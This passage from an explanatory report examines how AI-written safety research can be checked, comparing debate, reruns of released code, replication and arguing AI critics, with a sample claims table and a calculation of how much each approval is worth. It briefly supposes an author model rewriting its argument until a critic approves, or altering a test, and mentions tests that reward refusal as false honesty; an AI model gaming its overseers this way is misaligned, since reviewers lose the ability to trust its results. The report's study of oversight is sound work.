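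Kirgis and colleagues' experts encountered a milder form of the problem. One said his agent's paper was so dense and heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found, even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite both papers more clearly. Poor writing is easier to fix than ideas beyond human understanding, but a reviewer with only an hour will struggle to follow the paper in either case.

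Breaking an argument into parts, as in debate, helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a safety assessment. Some parts will still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a new one. Debate also has no good way to recombine uncertain parts that share assumptions. For example, the argument with ten pieces of evidence in the section on debate is robust only if one piece can be wrong without the others being wrong too.

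### Sorting a paper's claims by how to check them

In a made-up example, a paper reports on a training method meant to make a chat model honest. The untrained model lied on 60 of 200 test questions, and the trained model lied on 40. The paper makes four kinds of claim.

| Claim | How to check it | What a critic can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released code produces these two figures | Rerun the code | A run that anyone can repeat | Whether the test measures lying |
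| The fall is statistically significant ($p = 0.002$) | Recompute the statistics | The correct value, about 0.02 | Whether the authors left out other comparisons |
| The method works on other models | Replicate the training | A new result | Whether a failure is the method's fault or the critic's |
| The trained model will be honest with real users | Argue | Objections and other explanations | The claim itself |

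#### Rerunning and recomputing

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an ordinary program and an AI auditor on reported results. The program checked whether the numbers in each report could be traced to their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that did not match their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections were sound. Dong established the true results by rerunning the code, so others could confirm the auditor's objections the same way.

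The auditor flagged 65 of 140 faulty data items, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92, and the two together flagged 112.

The same auditor did worse on scientific code when it had no tests to consult. Over eight readings, it flagged 68.7% of the correct programs. Rewording the task to focus on the one step under review cut this to 36.0%, but also reduced the share of faulty programs it flagged from 87.7% to 72.8%. One independent researcher did all of this work, and the sample of 25 fabricated reports is small. Still, the auditor's objections were much more useful when someone could settle them by rerunning something.

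Rerunning a paper's code also takes some judgement. In *ReproBridge* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used released code to reproduce published results, and its numbers matched in 838 of 1,029 tasks. Two AI auditors then checked whether the matches were valid. OpenAI's Codex rejected 51 and Claude rejected four, so the success rate was 76.5% or 81.0% depending on the auditor. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes audits that led authors to correct their papers and code, but in one case the organisers withdrew a claimed error because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

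#### Replicating

Replication is more expensive, but agents can now do much of the engineering. However, if a test rewards a model for refusing to answer, every replication that uses it will show the same false improvement in honesty. A replication is more informative when someone else chooses the test, as when Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark hidden from their agents.

#### Arguing

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes automated checks of a paper's structure, the rigour of its argument and whether its experiments can be rerun. It leaves significance and novelty to human reviewers because those judgements have "no automated oracle". Whether a model's honesty on a test predicts its honesty with users is similarly hard to check automatically. An AI critic can still help with such questions by raising an objection that nobody had thought of, which a person can then investigate,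 but its approval is much less useful.

Suppose that half of the claims under review are unsound. A rerun approves 99% of the sound claims it can check and 5% of the unsound ones. A critic that can only argue approves 80% of sound claims and 60% of unsound ones. The chance that an approved claim is sound is then

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.05} \approx 95\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

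The rerun raises confidence from 50% to 95%, while the arguing critic raises it only to 57%. A second approval from a similar model adds even less. If the author model has rewritten the argument until the critic approves, that approval provides almost no evidence. Rewriting the argument does not change the result of a rerun, as long as the author model can't alter the test.

A laboratory with hundreds of AI-written papers could have critics rerun the code and recompute the statistics for all of them, using the logs as well as the manuscripts. Its experts could then focus on the few papers that a safety decision depends on, judging the claims that these checks can't settle and the assumptions that the papers share.
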